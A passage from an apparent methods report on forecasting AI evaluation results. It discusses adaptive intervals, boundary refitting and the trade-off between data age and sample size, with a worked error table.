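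*Adaptive intervals* change width after each forecast is checked. In a simple version with a 90% target, the interval widens by nine units after a miss and narrows by one unit after a hit. These changes balance when one forecast in ten misses, so long-run coverage matches the target even if conditions change. But the interval widens only after a miss, and the first miss may be the dangerous one. A tool that makes four forecasts a year would also need many years for its coverage to settle near 90%.

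Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting a boundary when too many new models exceed it. This rule reacts slowly or raises false alarms when there are few models. If 2% of models should exceed the boundary, a developer would expect one among 50 to do so. Even if nothing had changed, three or more would exceed it about 8% of the time.

### How much old data to keep

Pimpale and colleagues kept all earlier models at each step of their backtest, while the saturation study used only data from the previous half-year, which left seven or eight models for fitting in its main tests. Old data can bias a forecast, but discarding it leaves fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on the result.

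For a base rate, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests 20 datasets each quarter, where the base rate is about 25% and rises by a constant *r* each quarter. The developer forecasts the next quarter's rate by averaging the rates from the last *k* quarters. Chance adds an expected squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 / (20*k*), which falls as *k* grows. The average is also out of date by (*k* + 1) / 2 quarters, so drift adds a squared error of (*r*(*k* + 1) / 2)². The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

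| Quarters averaged | No drift | Rise of 1 point a quarter | Rise of 5 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 22.8 |

If there is no drift, the developer should use all the past data. With a rise of 5 points a quarter, averaging the last two quarters is most accurate, and a two-year average has more than twice the error. Even the two-quarter average has an error of about 10 points, because 40 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The developer also has to guess the rate of drift from the same scarce data. Testing several windows on past periods can help, provided the developer chooses one before scoring the next period.

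Learning how strongly each feature predicts the outcome takes more cases than estimating the overall level. It is therefore often better to fit the weights to several years of data and adjust only the level to the latest quarters, as in the repair that multiplied the odds by six. The old data make the predictions worse if the features have changed meaning, for instance because a test score now depends on better supporting software. Retesting a few old models with the current software would show how much of the change came from the measurement, if those models are still available. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models when it changed its tasks, partly because some were no longer public.
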